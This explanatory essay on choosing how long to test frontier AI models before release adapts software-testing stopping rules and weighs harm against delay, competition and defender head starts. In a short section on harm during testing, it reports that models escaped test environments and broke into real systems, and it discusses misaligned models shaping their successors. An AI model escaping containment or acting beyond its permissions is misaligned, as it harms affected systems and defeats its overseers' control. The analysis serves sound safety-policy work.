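Testers can relieve some of the pressure before a launch by starting during training. They can track indicators that take few resources to measure, such as benchmark scores and perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a sharp jump in a risky area may justify immediate investigation and, if closer tests confirm the concern, tighter security for the rest of training. But developers cannot yet reliably predict real-world abilities from these indicators, and some benchmarks provide little information until a model has been trained further to follow instructions and use its knowledge.

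A worrying result from an early checkpoint usually stays relevant, because further training tends to add capabilities rather than remove them. OpenAI raised its concern about Astra while still developing the model, so it could tighten security and continue testing before any release. A passing result is less likely to stay valid, because the model may acquire a dangerous capability the following week.

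The earlier compromise was to test a checkpoint for 15 days and the release candidate for five. With the starting values and no false alarms, 20 clean days lower p from 10 to 1.3 per cent, as before, if every model that is dangerous at release was already dangerous at the checkpoint. If only half of them were, p falls only to 3.8 per cent. The test results are the same in both cases, so evaluators need separate evidence of how much the model has changed since the checkpoint.

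Some developers are trying to provide this evidence by fully testing a nearby checkpoint, then using automated measures to check that later changes stay within set limits. The Forum considers these methods "not yet reliable", so developers make cautious assumptions about how capabilities might change. Google DeepMind checks for material changes at the end of each post-training run (refinement after a model's main training). It compares the new version with the last checkpoint that had a full assessment, so that small gains don't add up unnoticed. But the comparison relies partly on general benchmarks, so it may miss a narrow gain in a dangerous skill.

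Testing conditions can also differ from those after release. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. This is a reasonable precaution, but a model that fails a task in isolation may succeed when a user connects it to the internet and other tools. Evaluators can imitate some of those tools inside a closed system and should repeat the most important tests with the tools that users will have.

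Checkpoint results can also determine whether training continues. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run at the frontier. Smaller runs use less compute and can reveal problems early, but finding no problems in one is only weak evidence that a much larger run is safe, because the larger run may produce abilities that the smaller one did not.

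## Weighing expected harm against the cost of delay

A developer can choose which test to run next by ranking tests by how much they detect per day, but the ranking doesn't show whether even the best remaining test is worth the delay. To decide that, the developer has to compare the harm that another day of testing might prevent with what would be lost by releasing a day later. Software engineers have made this comparison for ordinary bugs for decades, and their formulas need only a few changes to suit the release of an AI model.

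### Release dates for software

*Software Testing by Statistical Methods* (Banks, Dashiell and colleagues, 1998) describes a 1974 result by Starr on an early version of this problem. A proofreader charges by the hour, and every misprint left in the text also costs money. The proofreader should stop once so few misprints remain that finding the next one would cost more than leaving it in.

Goel and Okumoto applied similar reasoning to software around 1980. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, set out the formula. Suppose a program contains N faults and testing finds each one at a rate of λ per day. After T days, about N × e^(−λT) faults remain, so the next day of testing will find about λ times that number. If fixing a fault after release costs k more than fixing it before, and a day of testing costs c, the best release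 date is the day when the saving no longer exceeds the cost:

T = (1/λ) × ln(λNk / c)

For example, suppose a program has 1,250 faults, λ is 0.02, and each late repair adds a fifth of the cost of a day's testing. The team should then test for about 80 days and release the program with about 250 faults remaining. Under the formula, the team should skip testing if the first day would save less than it costs, and should never use the system if late repairs would cost far more than the system is worth.

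The obvious difficulty is that nobody knows N. Dalal and Mallows published a solution in 1988, which *When Should One Stop Testing Software?*, an online note that borrows the title of their paper, explains with an example. They assumed that the number of faults is random, that testers discover each fault independently of the others, and that the distribution of discovery times is known. They also assumed that late repairs cost more than early ones and that the total cost of testing and delay rises over time in a known way. When λ and c are constant, the rule is to stop as soon as K, the number of faults found by day t, satisfies

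K ≤ (c/k) × (e^(λt) − 1) / λ

This is the same comparison as before, with an estimate in place of N. If testers have found K faults by day t, they can estimate that K / (e^(λt) − 1) remain. They stop when finding the remaining faults at rate λ would save less than c per day.

The note applies the rule to simulated data with 1,250 faults and the costs in the example above. The team stops on day 82, after finding 989 faults, and correctly estimates that about 261 remain. If late repairs cost five times as much, the team should test for about 160 days and leave about 50 faults undiscovered.

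Dalal and Mallows later acknowledged in *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (1990) that their method relies on a "crucial assumption" that the distribution of the fault-finding rate is known. This is reasonable when the same teams keep building and testing similar modules, and Dalal and Mallows proposed ways to update the estimate when it is not. Banks and colleagues found the full method "dauntingly complex to implement" and thought it unclear whether it would save much money in real projects.

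### How a dangerous capability differs from a bug

Programmers usually fix the software faults that testers find. But when testers find that an AI model can break into hardened systems, the model still has that ability. The developer must withhold the model, restrict its release or add safeguards, and further findings of the same kind change little. The release decision therefore depends on the chance of a first such finding, not the number of faults remaining.

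In the software example, each of the 261 remaining faults counts as much as a fifth of a day's testing, so miscounting them by 20 or 30 hardly matters. The losses from releasing an AI model also differ in this respect, because one missed danger can account for nearly all of them.

The developer also has less data. The software team could estimate λ from 989 discoveries, but an AI developer whose tests find nothing alarming has none.

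### The simplest release rule

Suppose a developer tests a model until a test flags it as dangerous or the developer decides to stop. If a test flags the model, the developer holds it back, and otherwise releases it. As in the earlier examples, the tests never flag an acceptable model. L is the net loss from releasing a dangerous model compared with holding it back.

The chance that testing exposes a danger on a given day is λ × p, since the model has to be dangerous and the tests have to reveal it. An alarm saves L, so a day of testing is worth λ × p × L on average, and it costs c. The developer should continue while

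λ × p × L > c

and stop when p reaches

p* = c / (λL)

Suppose earlier stages have lowered p from the starting value of 10 per cent to 5 per cent. With λ at 0.10, L at 1,000 and c at 1, the first day of testing is worth about 5, which exceeds the delay cost of 1, so testing should begin. It should end when p reaches 1 / (0.10 × 1,000), or 1 per cent.

To find how long that takes, it helps to use odds, the chance that the model is dangerous divided by the chance that it is acceptable. Each silent day multiplies the odds by e^(−λ). They have to fall from 0.05/0.95 to 0.01/0.99, a factor of 5.21, which takes

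ln(5.21) / 0.10 = 16.5 days

If L is 10,000, p* is 0.1 per cent and the developer should test for 39.6 days. (These figures let an alarm sound at any moment, so they differ slightly from the earlier ones, which counted whole days.)

The table shows what happens if the developer chooses a different deadline when L is 1,000. All costs are in days of delay.

| Maximum days of testing | Expected loss from a missed danger | Expected cost of delay | Total |
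|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 18.4 | 9.8 | 28.2 |
| 16.5 | 9.6 | 16.1 | 25.7 |
| 28 | 3.0 | 27.1 | 30.1 |
| 60 | 0.1 | 57.5 | 57.6 |

The best deadline cuts the total loss from harm and delay roughly in half, but missing it by a week or so makes little difference. Testing for 60 days is worse than not testing at all, because the last month adds delay and prevents almost no harm.

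The EU Code's example of 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, would be the best deadline if L were about 3,100, meaning that releasing a dangerous model would do as much harm as eight and a half years of delay. This assumes that testing continues through weekends. If testers work only on weekdays but delay does the same harm every day, L would be about 2,000.

### Why the best rule is a deadline

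In this calculation, the developer can work out before testing starts what p will be after 16.5 days without an alarm, so it can set the end date in advance. Checking the results each day helps only because an alarm can end testing early. The best sequential rule is therefore to test for a fixed period, calculated from p, λ, L and c, and to stop early if there is an alarm.

*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter, explains why it is enough to compare stopping now with testing for one more day. If another day of testing is not worth the delay today, it will not be worth it tomorrow either, because p can only fall while the tests find nothing. The chapter gives a similar result for proofreading. If the number of misprints follows a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts of random events, and each reading catches each remaining misprint with the same probability,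 the best plan is to do a fixed number of readings, regardless of how many misprints the first ones catch.

Economists use the same rule to decide when to stop working on an invention that may be impossible. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2015) models inventors who become less optimistic the longer they go without success. It is efficient for them to continue until the probability that the invention is feasible falls to c / (λv), where v is the value of a success. Replacing v with L gives p*.

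### Ending the tests and approving the release

At the stopping point, the remaining expected loss is p* × L, which equals c/λ. With λ at 0.10, this loss equals 10 days of delay, whatever the value of L. With λ at 0.017, it equals about 59 days, and p* is 5.9 per cent when L is 1,000. A model that starts at 5 per cent would then get no further testing, because the tests are too slow to be worth running. Stopping for this reason gives the developer no evidence that the model is safe.

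Approving a release therefore needs its own condition. Let V be the value of releasing an acceptable model now instead of never. Release is worthwhile when

p × L < (1 − p) × V

Suppose a successor will replace the model in 180 days and each day of use is worth 1. V is then 180 and falls by 1 with each day of delay. If L is 1,000 and p is 5 per cent, an immediate release has an expected loss of 50 and an expected benefit of 171. It would do more good than harm on average, although testing first would be better.

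If L is 10,000, the expected loss is 500 and the developer should not release the model yet. After 39.6 days of testing without an alarm, the expected loss is down to 10 and V is still about 140, so release is worthwhile. Before testing begins, the plan to test for that long and release if there is no alarm has an expected value of about 124, allowing for alarms and missed dangers, compared with zero for withholding the model.

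With λ at 0.017, the same plan would take 129 days and leave 51 days of use. Its expected value is about −7, so withholding the model is slightly better than testing and releasing it. To make release worthwhile, the developer would need better tests or safeguards that reduce L.

These examples also show that the p* rule works only if the developer would otherwise release the model today. If release is not yet justified, one more day of testing may not change the decision, while 40 days might. The developer then has to compare whole testing plans instead of deciding one day at a time.

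Companies face a similar decision about when to replace a working prediction model with a new one that is still improving as data arrive. *The Challenger* (Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues, 2025) finds that the speed of learning mainly determines when to stop experimenting, and that costs determine whether the switch is profitable.

### When results can point either way

Many tests can raise or lower p. An acceptable model may do badly in an expert exercise and a dangerous one may do well, so a bad result should not always end testing. For such tests the developer needs two boundaries for p, as in Wald's test, but sets them from the costs rather than from chosen error rates. It releases the model if p falls below the lower boundary, withholds it if p rises above the upper one, and keeps testing in between.

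The developer can find them by starting from the last possible day and working backwards. Suppose an expert exercise takes ten days and gives a bad result for 80 per cent of dangerous models and 20 per cent of acceptable ones. L is 1,000, and permanently withholding an acceptable model causes a loss of 250, not counting the cost of delay.

When no exercises remain, the expected loss is 1,000p from releasing the model and 250(1 − p) from withholding it. These are equal when p is 20 per cent, so the developer releases the model below that level and withholds it above.

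Next, suppose time remains for one exercise, after which the developer will release the model if the result is good and withhold it if the result is bad. The expected loss is 10 for the delay, plus 200p for missed dangers and 50(1 − p) for false alarms, which totals 60 + 150p. Testing has a lower expected loss than immediate release when p is above 7.1 per cent, and a lower expected loss than withholding when p is below 47.5 per cent. The developer can then use these losses to work out the boundaries for two exercises, then three, and continue in the same way.

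| Exercises that still fit before the last day | Release if p is below | Withhold if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| One | 7.1% | 47.5% |
| Two | 3.4% | 73.2% |

The boundaries move apart when more time remains, because later results can still correct a misleading early one. If p is 5 per cent and there is time for two exercises, the developer should run the first. A good result lowers p to 1.3 per cent, and the developer releases the model. A bad result raises p to 17.4 per cent, and the developer runs the second exercise. If that also goes badly, p rises to 45.7 per cent and the developer withholds the model. If it goes well, p returns to 5 per cent and the developer releases the model.

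If p is 5 per cent and there is time for only one exercise, the developer should release the model without running it, because even a bad result would leave p below 20 per cent and so would not change the decision. A developer that looked only one exercise ahead would therefore stop too early when it had time for two. *On optimality of one-bug-look-ahead policies for a software testing model* (2007) gives a counterexample of this kind for a published software release rule. Using real credit-scoring data, Digalakis and colleagues similarly found that rules based only on the current estimate could reject promising models because of noisy early results. A rule that projected the trend forward was more stable.

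Working backwards is easy here because p summarises all the past results. If the decision depends on the full history, the number of cases quickly becomes unmanageable. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives an example in which 20 observations with ten possible values each produce too many cases for a computer to work through. Developers can instead calculate boundaries for a few planned looks, such as the end of each stage.

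### When the detection rate changes

The p* rule assumes that testers find every danger at the same rate, but they usually find the easy ones first. *Optimum Testing Time of Software using Size-Biased Concepts* (Chakraborty, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2019) measures the size of a bug by how many inputs would eventually reach it. Large bugs tend to turn up early, so the ones that remain are harder to find. The paper treats bugs that very few inputs reach as harmless. That assumption is less true of an AI model, because attackers may search for the rare prompt that triggers a flaw.

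Suppose testers would find the danger at a rate of 0.18 per day in half of the dangerous models and 0.02 per day in the other half. The average rate is still 0.10 at the start. After 16.5 days without finding a danger, a team that assumed a constant rate would believe that p was 1 per cent when it was really 2 per cent. Of the dangerous models still undetected, 93 per cent would be those with the lower rate.

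A team that knew about the mixture would test for only about 11 days if L were 1,000, because the remaining dangers would take too long to find. If L were 10,000, it would test for about 83 days instead of 40. A falling detection rate can make the best testing period shorter or longer, depending on how much is at stake. The day-by-day rule works in both cases because each extra day of testing is worth less than the one before.

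The rule fails when a test produces nothing until it is complete. Consider an experiment that takes 25 days and catches 80 per cent of dangerous models. On each of the first 24 days, the chance of an alarm is zero, so a developer that looked one day ahead would never start. But if p is 5 per cent and L is 1,000, the whole experiment prevents an expected loss of 40 and costs 25. The textbook's remedy is to compare stopping now with stopping at every possible later date. For a single test that takes t days and catches a share d of dangerous models, this means running it if

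(d / t) × p × L > c

The ratio d/t also determines the order of the tests, so a developer can work down the ranked list and stop at the first test that fails this condition, as long as it updates p after each result and the tests do not overlap much.

### Very large losses

Some people think the worst outcomes of a release could be so bad that no finite L describes them. If L is infinite, p* is zero and testing never ends. If L is large but finite, the deadline grows slowly as L increases. When λ is 0.10, each tenfold increase in L adds about 23 days, so an L of one billion gives a deadline of about 155 days.

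That figure is less reassuring than it looks. The odds of danger would have to fall by a factor of about five million to reach the new p*, and it is hard to believe any series of tests could justify such confidence. The calculation reaches the new p* only by assuming that λ stays at 0.10 for every danger, so it does not account for unmeasured risks.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how little a clean result can show about rare harms. If a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one to 1 in 2,000, a clean run of 520 prompts multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.77, which would lower p from 5 to about 3.9 per cent. Lowering p to 1 per cent would take a clean run of about 3,300 prompts. If both rates were ten times higher, 520 clean prompts would lower p to about 0.4 per cent. Kaur concludes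 that for the rarest harms, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

When L is very large, the release condition therefore matters more than the stopping date. If V is 180 and L is one million, release is justified only when p is below about 0.018 per cent. A developer that cannot credibly get p that low should reduce L instead, for example by limiting who can use the model.

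### Releases that cannot be undone

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, add safeguards or cut off a user. Nobody can recall a model after its developer publishes the weights, the numerical parameters that allow anyone to run a copy. Publishing the weights therefore increases the potential harm, because the harm can continue after people discover it.

Suppose releasing a dangerous model causes 1,000 units of harm if the developer hosts it and can withdraw it, and 10,000 if the developer publishes the weights. With p at 5 per cent and λ at 0.10, the deadlines are 16.5 and 39.6 days. The developer could start hosting the model after 16.5 days and continue testing for at least another 23 before publishing the weights. It would also learn from how people used the hosted version, and that evidence is worth waiting for because it could not change the decision after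 publication.

But L should include only the harm that the release adds. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that holding back a model delays only those who cannot get a similar one elsewhere. In the paper's baseline, sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and ordinary defenders need about 1.43 years, so restriction would delay the defenders more. Publishing the weights, however, would also give the model to less capable attackers who could not otherwise get it. Commey also adds a one-time term for losses that persist because nobody can recall the weights. Any of the paper's four policies, which range from controlled access to publishing the weights with minimal restrictions, can come out best depending on the inputs.

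One of the four gives selected defenders access before everyone else. The head start helps only if they put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. This happens about 71 per cent of the time under Commey's baseline for attackers, assuming an illustrative average of two months for defenders to act and a three-month window. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to study the same choice for Claude Mythos Preview and favours early access for defenders across the range of costs it examines. It also finds that a release's effect on welfare depends on how much more capable the new model is than the previous one, rather than on its overall level of capability. A developer could therefore need a smaller L for a minor upgrade, even to a very capable model.

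### Guessed inputs

The most common objection to such calculations is that nobody knows p, λ or L. A developer could choose numbers that justify the launch date it already wanted, and the formula would make the result look more scientific than it is.

But a stopping date, like a fixed threshold, already implies such numbers. If p is 5 per cent and λ is 0.10, a developer that stops after three days without finding a problem is acting as if L were about 270, which means that releasing a dangerous model is only as bad as nine months of delay. Critics can dispute that figure, or the estimate of λ behind it, much more easily than a statement that testing was "sufficient".

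Explicit numbers can still give a false sense of precision. Commey ran the calculation for 2,048 combinations of inputs in each of three sets of ranges, and how often each policy came out best depended strongly on the ranges. Banks and colleagues suggested estimating costs only to the nearest power of ten, which seems to be about as precisely as anyone can know L. A developer can also allow a margin for error. *AdaStop* (2026), a method for testing neural networks, normally stops when the estimated rate of new faults falls below the cost of a test divided by the value of finding a fault. For cautious users, it continues testing until the upper end of the rate's confidence interval is below that level.

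Some inputs affect the best number of days much more than others. The table gives that number for different values of λ and L, with p starting at 5 per cent.

| Detection rate (λ) | L = 1,000 | L = 10,000 | L = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.017 | 0 | 129 | 264 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 65 | 111 |
| 0.10 | 16.5 | 40 | 63 |
| 0.50 | 6.5 | 11 | 16 |

Uncertainty about λ affects the best deadline most. When L is 10,000, the deadline ranges from 11 to 129 days depending on λ, whereas at a λ of 0.10, a hundredfold change in L moves it only from 16.5 to 63 days. Lowering λ can either lengthen or shorten testing. When L is 1,000, lowering λ from 0.50 to 0.05 lengthens testing because dangers take longer to find, but at 0.017 further testing is not worth the delay. The other inputs matter less. If L is 1,000 and λ is 0.10, raising p to 10 per cent gives a deadline of 24 days, and halving it instead gives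 9. Doubling c has the same effect as halving L and shortens testing to 9.5 days.

Developers should therefore put more effort into measuring λ than into refining L. Software engineers can measure it by planting artificial faults in a program and counting how many their tests catch. Banks and colleagues calculated that showing a set of tests misses no more than about 1 per cent of faults, rather than 2 per cent, takes at least 299 programs altered in this way. An AI developer could train a few models to have a harmless hidden skill and measure how long testers take to find it. This would give only a rough estimate of λ, but a better one than a guess.

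Better tests can also raise λ, and this may save more time than any change to the stopping rule. Kaur compares large benchmarks with a red-teaming campaign that would draw harmful behaviour from 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. These rates are illustrative. If one such campaign finds nothing, the odds of danger fall by a factor of nine, and p drops from 5 to about 0.6 per cent. With λ at 0.10, the same reduction takes 22 days of testing that finds nothing. But the campaign has to distinguish dangerous models from acceptable ones. If it also drew harmful behaviour from 85 per cent of acceptable models, five campaigns that found nothing would provide less evidence than one with the original 10 per cent rate.

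## What another week of testing costs, and to whom

To keep the arithmetic simple, the calculations so far set the delay cost, c, to 1 and measured the harm from a dangerous release, L, in days of delay. But c combines losses that fall on different people. The developer loses income and market position, users go without a better product, people who protect computer systems go without a better tool, and evaluators spend time and computing power. Anyone who overestimates c will underestimate L in these units and stop testing too early.

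### The developer's revenue and lead

Anthropic has said more than most developers about what it lost by delaying a release. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei said the company held Claude Mythos back for four months for safety. Tech Trenches quotes his estimate that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding the model from February to June 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. He doesn't put a dollar figure on the loss in any of these statements.

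Part of the hold may have cost Anthropic nothing. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* suggests a shortage of computing power also influenced the decision to restrict the model. A company without enough chips to serve a model to everyone can't earn the full revenue from it anyway, and it can test while it waits for capacity.

Caution can also benefit a developer. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. WPXI reports that the company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day he announced a delay to its next training run. But Tech Trenches points out that MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forces index funds to buy it, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

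Amodei also worries about the American lead over China, which he says is rarely more than six to twelve months. Holding back releases might not shrink this lead much. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months, and one by the think tank IFP that Chinese developers make up about six and a half months through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If American companies held every new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. This holds only if all the leading American companies wait. If one waits alone, Chinese developers can learn from its rivals' models while those rivals take its customers.

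### Users, defenders and evaluators

AI Futures Notes lists several things the public loses when a release is late, including help with safety research and a better understanding of what AI can do. No one seems to have published an estimate of what a week of these benefits is worth. Users still have the older models, so they lose only the difference between the new model and the best one already available, which may be very little for a minor upgrade.

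Delaying a release can hurt defenders. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, used early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities, roughly ten times the number found with Claude Opus 4.6, according to *The Oracle's Gambit*. If Anthropic had withheld the model from everyone, many of those flaws would probably have gone unfixed for longer.

At the illustrative rates in Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers have a 61 per cent chance of finding a substitute for the model within a year if it isn't released, and ordinary defenders have a 50 per cent chance. If the model is equally useful to everyone, releasing it after that year would raise the defenders' expected capability more than the sophisticated attackers', but it would raise less skilled attackers' the most. Whether another month's delay helps or hurts security therefore depends on which attackers do most of the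 damage.

Of the evaluators' costs, only those that grow with each day of testing, such as salaries and computing, belong in c. The price of an unpublished software flaw for a hacking test matters when deciding whether to build the test, but it is the same whether testing lasts one week or four. AISI's long hacking attempts were cheap, but evaluators told Axios that some larger security tests were becoming too expensive to build and run. Evaluators don't appear to publish what a day of their staff's time costs. The greater loss may be that the same few specialists can't test another model that week.

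### Why a developer's cost differs from society's

Even if a developer and the public agreed on p and λ, they would usually want to stop testing on different dates. Commey describes a private developer as maximising its profit minus the share of the harm it bears. That share may be small, because most victims of a cyber attack or an epidemic would have no connection to the developer.

The effect follows from the p* rule. With p at 5 per cent, λ at 0.10, L at 1,000 and c at 1, the best deadline for society is 16.5 days. Suppose the developer bears half the delay cost and a fifth of the harm. Its own stopping point is

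0.5 / (0.10 × 200) = 2.5 per cent

The developer reaches its stopping point after 7.2 days without an alarm. Society's expected loss from harm and delay is then about 31, compared with 25.7 at the best deadline. A developer that bore all of the loss from delay and a tenth of the loss from harm would have a stopping point of 10 per cent and wouldn't test at all.

In general, a developer stops testing too early if it bears a larger share of the delay cost than of the harm. A developer can also test for too long. For example, a company that one scandal could ruin might bear a fifth of the harm but only a tenth of the delay cost, in which case it would test for 23.5 days.

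A developer can even lose more from delay than society does. When a customer switches to a rival's equally good model, the developer loses a sale, but the customer loses almost nothing and the rival gains the revenue. The developer counts the whole lost sale in its c, but most of that loss cancels out for society.

### Two firms racing to release

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preprint (Qi, 2026), analyses how this competition affects release dates. Two firms each develop a model and choose when to release it. Quality rises predictably with development time, but more and more slowly, and better models do less harm when released. The first firm to release takes more of the market. Both firms prefer to receive income sooner, and neither pays for the harm.

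A firm without a rival would wait until further improvement was no longer worth the delay in income. With a rival, each firm can gain by releasing just before the other, so both release as soon as going first is as profitable as following later. In Qi's numerical example, where the first firm takes 70 per cent of the market, a lone firm would release at time 2.40 (in arbitrary units) and two competitors at 0.38, while the best time for society is 2.64. At 0.38 the models have reached only 32 per cent of their maximum quality, compared with 93 per cent at 2.64. Competition causes most of the gap, since even a lone firm that ignored the harm would wait until 2.40.

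The race also makes a developer's c vary from day to day. A week's delay costs little if no rival is ready to release, but if a rival launches during that week, a firm that would have been first has its share cut from 70 to 30 per cent.

Qi then compares several policies. A minimum quality standard set at the social optimum makes both firms wait until they reach it, and a somewhat weaker standard still helps. A tax equal to the harm moves the release from 0.38 to 0.78. It closes only 54 per cent of the gap in social welfare, because firms pay for the harm but still race each other. Most surprisingly, Qi claims that a mandatory wait between declaring a model finished and releasing it leaves society worse off than no rule.

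This claim depends on quality lock-in, the assumption that a firm can't improve its model during the wait. Qi reasons that firms will declare their models finished earlier to make up for the wait, and so release less developed models on the same date as before. In the example, a wait of 0.19 lowers quality at release from 32 to 17 per cent of the maximum. Qi accepts that if firms can keep improving their models during the wait, it raises quality instead.

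Even with lock-in, the payoffs in Qi's equations give firms no reason to declare their models finished earlier under a mandatory wait. The wait postpones income equally for the firm that goes first and the one that follows, so it reduces both payoffs by the same proportion and doesn't change when going first becomes worthwhile. Firms should then declare at 0.38, as they would have without the rule, and release later at the same quality. The proof includes the claim that they will declare earlier, but doesn't derive it from the payoffs. Firms would need some other reason to keep to the old release date, such as a competitor in a country without a mandatory wait.

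The preprint also leaves out much of what testing is for. It assumes that better models do less harm, but being better at hacking can make a model both more useful and more dangerous. It also assumes that everyone knows the harm in advance, so nobody learns anything during the wait. Qi acknowledges that a wait could be worthwhile if it helped separate good models from bad ones.

Lock-in may apply to China's security assessment, which Qi gives as a real example, but elsewhere developers often change a model or its safeguards while evaluators test it. The preprint therefore gives reason to be careful with rules that freeze a model, but little evidence against waiting periods in general. Its case for standards is stronger, although Qi notes that the EU has struggled to specify technical standards and that a standard nobody can define precisely may just add another delay.

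### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can make a delay less harmful by letting some people use the model early. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview through a restricted release called Project Glasswing, which it announced on 7 April 2026. The partners received $100 million in credits, according to R&D World. The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Mythos* that releasing the model to "anyone with a credit card" would have given attackers access to previously unknown flaws in essentially all software.

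*The Oracle's Gambit* calculates how long such a head start should last. A lab chooses how many weeks to give its new model only to defenders, while attackers use the previous one. The two sides then compete over a few software flaws, and each can attempt one step a week. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it everywhere. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work one out from a shipped patch.

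The table gives the estimated chance of completing each step in a week.

| Step | With Claude Opus 4.6 | With Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Work out an exploit from a patch | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Write a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test a patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

A step with a 0.31 chance of being completed each week takes 1/0.31, or about 3.2 weeks, on average. If both sides have Mythos Preview and work on a single flaw, the attacker needs about 7.1 weeks to produce an exploit and the defender needs about 10.2 weeks to ship a patch. This is why giving both sides a better model doesn't help defenders much. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34. If the defender has Mythos Preview but the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the exploit takes about 11.7 weeks, so on average the patch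 comes first.

In the two-flaw calibration for Mythos Preview, the best head start is 24 weeks, which lowers attack frequency from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27. With one flaw, the best head start is 12 weeks. In trials that varied the estimated rates in the one-flaw version, some head start was better than none 95 per cent of the time.

The result is much stronger evidence for giving defenders some head start than for making it 168 days. Five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated the rates in the table from benchmark results and other published evidence. Varying the rates shows how much the experts' disagreements affect the result, but it can't reveal an error that all five share.

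The researchers also chose a value for the weekly loss from delay instead of measuring it. They tried a range of values and settled on 0.05, on a scale where a week's attack on an unpatched flaw does damage of 1. At that rate, the 24 weeks of delay cause a loss of 1.2 and improve defenders' welfare by 3.48. If the loss were more than about 0.145 a week, a 24-week head start would be worse than immediate release, although a shorter one might still be worthwhile.

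The calculation also assumes that attackers can't get an equivalent model before the public release. At Commey's baseline rate, sophisticated attackers would have about a 35 per cent chance of finding a substitute within 168 days.

Glasswing's partners had at most 12 weeks between the April announcement and the end of the hold in June. *The Oracle's Gambit* warns that a lab may choose a shorter head start than would be best for society, because it weighs its own cost of delay against the benefit to defenders. Qi expects limited releases to get shorter as the advantage of being first grows.

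Restricted release reduces the delay cost, c, for a developer that is still testing. Suppose that supplying selected partners halves c from 1 to 0.5. In the earlier example, p* then falls from 1 to 0.5 per cent, and the best deadline moves from 16.5 to 23.5 days. The developer also has to count any harm that partners might cause, for example by leaking access. Delay still harms defenders outside the programme, and Commey notes that they may maintain software and systems that the selected partners would never reach.

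### Internal use during a delay

Delaying a public release doesn't prevent harm from a model that the developer is already using. AI Futures Notes argues that internal use may matter more than release. If a company uses a misaligned model (one with goals its developers did not intend) to build its successor, the successor may have bad goals too. By the time the company decides whether to release the successor, it may be too late to correct those goals. A long delay also leaves the public less aware of what the newest models can do.

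The author tentatively thinks that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because it posed little risk of a global catastrophe. But they accept that delaying the first models with a real potential for catastrophic misuse would probably reduce risk in the short term. They also think early release has a serious disadvantage, because rivals can use the model to speed up their own AI research.

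If a developer delays only the public release, L should include only the harm that would begin with the release. If internal use accounts for half of the 1,000 units of harm, L is 500 and the best testing deadline falls from 16.5 to 9.5 days. Testing is worth more than this calculation implies if an alarm would also lead the developer to stop using the model internally.

A company can delay internal use as well as public release. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic has accepted "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment". In one case, the company limited its own use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Delaying internal use is harder on the developer, because its engineers lose access to the new model, but it guards against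 harm from internal use that could occur even if public release were delayed.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that making a company wait 60 days before using each new model for AI research would delay superintelligence by about four months. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay it by about 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Both forecasts come from a single model of AI progress, made by the AI Futures Project, and depend heavily on its assumptions.

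### Harm caused by testing

Testing can itself do damage. CyberScoop reports that in 2026, models from several companies escaped their test environments and in some cases broke into real systems.

To include this in the calculation, let g be the average harm that a dangerous model does during one day of testing, in the same units as L. Another day is worthwhile while

λ × p × L > c + p × g

and the stopping point becomes

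p* = c / (λL − g)

With the earlier numbers, setting g to 20 raises p* from 1 to 1.25 per cent and shortens the best deadline from 16.5 to 14.3 days. Setting g to 50 shortens the deadline to 9.5 days. If g is 100 or more, a day of testing causes at least as much expected harm as it prevents.

A model that does a lot of damage during tests may do even more after release, so L may also be too low, and the developer shouldn't necessarily release the model sooner. The developer could instead withhold it or test it in a more secure system. Better isolation reduces g, but it may also reduce λ by hiding what the model could do with internet access.

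### Anthropic's six-week training delay

The delay Amodei announced on 30 November applies to pretraining, which Anthropic moved from November to January at the earliest to improve security and alignment. WPXI reports that he called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though this is probably a slight underestimate.

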